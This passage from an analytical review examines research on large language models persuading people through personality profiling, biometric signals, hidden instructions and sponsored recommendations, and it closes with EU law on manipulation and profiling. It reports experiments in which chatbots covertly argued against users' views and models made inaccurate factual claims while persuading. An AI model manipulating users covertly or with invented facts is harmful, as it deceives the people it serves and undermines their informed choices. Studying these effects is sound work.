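Personalisation helped, but far less than the other changes, and no method of personalising added more than one point. The models also had better information than a profile inferred from posts would provide. In the simplest method, they received the person's own opinion on the issue and the reasons for it. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had earlier found no advantage when GPT-4 tailored messages to personal attributes, even when it used more of them.

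Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A chatbot that misleads everyone with invented statistics may therefore be more dangerous than one that infers users' personalities.

These models are now old, and newer ones may make better use of personal details. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed only one study that explicitly personalised messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings on personalisation conflicting and notes that earlier work mostly measured beliefs rather than behaviour.

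### Signals from the body

A persuader could also adapt to a person's state from moment to moment. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size. When people didn't know about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive with the data than without it, on a seven-point scale. Across all the conversations, people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those with the data and 26% of those without.

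The large effect may not come from the hidden personal data, because the two versions of the chatbot also had different instructions. The one with the data was told to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt, and the other was not. Those instructions alone could have changed how the chatbot argued. For example, its replies contained fewer questions when it had the data. Testing whether the body signals mattered would require a group whose chatbot had the same instructions but received someone else's signals, much like a swapped profile.

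### How mistakes reduce the gain from targeting

Even if matching works, mistakes in the profile cancel much of the benefit. Suppose a persuader has one message for extraverts and another for introverts. Compared with a neutral message, the right one raises the chance that someone responds by *g*, and the wrong one lowers it by *g*. If the persuader classifies a share *p* of people correctly, the average gain is

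*pg* − (1 − *p*)*g* = (2*p* − 1)*g*.

A correlation of .29, about what GPT-4 reached on Facebook posts, puts 59% of people on the correct side of the median. The average gain is then about 0.19*g*, so mistakes remove about four-fifths of the persuader's benefit.

The calculation assumes that a match helps as much as a mismatch hurts, that everyone reacts equally strongly, and that misclassified people respond like anyone else with the same trait. The second assumption is too pessimistic, because a person who is barely more extraverted than average probably cares little which message they get, and a model makes most of its mistakes about people near the middle. If a message's effect grows in proportion to a person's distance from the average, and the scores follow a bell curve, the share of the benefit that remains equals the correlation itself.

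| Source of the trait scores | Correlation | Benefit kept if all react equally | Benefit kept if reactions grow with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with an ordinary assistant | .12 | 8% | 12% |
| Facebook posts | .29 | 19% | 29% |
| Chat that probes personality | .44 | 29% | 44% |
| Facebook Likes, trained program | .56 | 38% | 56% |

The first assumption may be too optimistic. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, a mismatch hurt charity appeals more consistently than a match helped them. The paper suggests that a message clearly meant for someone else seems less relevant than a generic one. At 59% accuracy, targeting reduces persuasion overall if a mismatch hurts more than about 1.5 times as much as a match helps. A cautious persuader could send tailored messages only to people with extreme scores, whom the model classifies more reliably, and a neutral message to everyone else.

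A small average gain can still matter to someone who reaches millions of people. Suppose that 2% of people respond to a neutral message and 2.5% would respond to the right version. If everyone reacted equally, choosing the version from traits inferred from posts would get about 2.09% to respond. Among ten million people, that is about 9,400 extra responses, which could matter in a close election. But a better message that raised everyone's chance of responding by half a percentage point would add 50,000. Hackenburg's results suggest that improving the message for everyone is also the more realistic way to get more responses.

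### Facts that people state

A persuader who uses facts that people have stated makes fewer mistakes. If Ruth writes that she repairs bicycles, a shop can advertise spokes to her without inferring anything about her personality. If such facts were right 95% of the time, the same formula would give an average gain of 0.9*g*. Stated facts can also show what she needs, while a trait at best suggests how to describe the product to her. The puzzle-game campaign also relied on such facts, because it began with people who already liked similar games.

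However, working someone's background into an argument doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about an imaginary city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and an assistant running on GPT-5.4 argued against doing so. For some people, the assistant used analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis. It was most persuasive when it did neither. Either addition alone made it less persuasive, but the two together did not.

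The announcement may have been part of the problem, since the assistant told people it was explaining things "based on your background". Using the same facts more subtly might have worked better. But even the plain assistant had a strong effect. In every group, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

### Does a convincing profile make persuasion easier?

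The evidence so far concerns profiles used to tailor messages. A profile might also earn trust by feeling accurate, and so make later advice more persuasive, but no study appears to have tested this whole sequence. The case for it rests on separate experiments. Forer's students believed in his test after accepting its general personality sketch, and people in the experiment by Lee and colleagues found favourable but fictitious AI predictions fairly convincing. Neither experiment included a later attempt to persuade people of something else.

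Evidence on disclosure is weak. The five-day Google DeepMind experiment found slightly more disclosure with a chatbot that had memory, but the difference may have been due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which personalisation made people more likely to see a chatbot as a friend than as a tool but did not make it more appealing. The chatbots in both experiments remembered earlier conversations, but neither experiment tested what happens when a chatbot tells people what they are like.

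The link between trust and persuasion is also uncertain. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted the assistant more were more easily persuaded, but neither the references to their background nor the warm tone worked by raising trust. In Goel's (2025) experiment, reported in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, everyone discussed a false or unsupported political belief with ChatGPT, but some thought they were talking to a human expert, some to a layperson and some to ChatGPT. Afterwards, 29% had switched to a more accurate belief. Believing the source was an expert increased the effect, but knowing it was ChatGPT did not. A chatbot can evidently persuade people without any special trust in it, so a convincing profile may add little to its persuasiveness.

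A wrong profile could still help a persuader by prompting corrections. If Ruth responds to a wrong guess by mentioning her unfinished bicycle frames, the chatbot gains a fact more useful than its guess. This works even if she doesn't trust the chatbot, as long as she wants to correct it.

### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a familiar assistant could secretly change its users' minds. They built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 American voters. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences from it. After four weeks of use, average trust in the platform had risen from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

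For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

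One reason for the difference is that 40% of the people with the secret persuader never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the platform. When the topic did come up, the sentences that mentioned it totalled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The secret persuader's effect was 0.060 among people who had trusted the platform from the start and 0.021 among the rest, but this gap could easily be due to chance.

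Participants with the secret persuader were also somewhat more likely to say that the platform was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would risk losing more of them.

Hidden persuasion would be easier when users raise the subject themselves. Ruth is unlikely to ask an assistant about basic income, but she might ask which insurance to buy. The assistant would then have her full attention and a good reason to discuss her circumstances.

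### Warnings

Telling people about an attempt to influence them helps them resist it in some experiments and not in others. When Matz and colleagues told people in 2024 that an AI had written adverts for different personalities, they still preferred the adverts that matched their own personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result with pop-up warnings on political adverts. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people shopped for books with a chatbot's help. One book in five was sponsored, and more than half of the people chose a sponsored one even after learning that the chatbot would promote certain products.

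By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a campaign chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. The advantage of Wei's chatbot with body signals also shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33 after people learned about the sensors. But they always learned this halfway through, so they may just have grown tired of arguing.

A warning such as "This advert is based on your personality" also leaves out that the insurer thinks Ruth is anxious and that it chose the message to make her more so. Those are the facts she would most need to know.

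### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, but the ban is narrow. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
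- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break this rule without intending harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But according to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. An advert that frightens Ruth into buying a slightly overpriced policy would probably not cause significant harm, but one that led a person with a gambling problem to lose their savings might.

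The Act separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The same threshold of significant harm applies. The list does not include ordinary anxiety, which a model can look for in people's posts.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies even if nobody suffers harm. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests, reliability or behaviour. Scoring Ruth's conscientiousness from her posts would count as profiling, even if the posts were public. A company needs a legal basis to do this and must generally tell her. If she objects to the company using her profile for direct marketing, it has to stop. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing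 someone a loan, but choosing an advert will rarely count as such a decision.

Stricter rules protect data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation. Companies generally need explicit consent to use such data, with exceptions such as information that people have clearly made public themselves. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the stricter rules also cover data that reveal these things only indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A guess that Ruth votes for a left-wing party because she posts about buses could therefore be protected even if it is wrong. Conscientiousness is not a protected category, so only the ordinary rules apply to an inference about it.

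The EU's Digital Services Act also bars online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with sensitive data. An EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, prohibits such profiling for online political adverts and requires people's explicit consent before advertisers use their other personal data to target them.

The AI Act's condition about decisions is especially hard to prove for one person. In the example where targeting raised the response rate from 2% to 2.09%, about one in seven of those who responded would not have responded to the neutral message. A regulator could show this with an experiment on the whole group, but neither the regulator nor Ruth could tell whether she would have responded to the neutral message.
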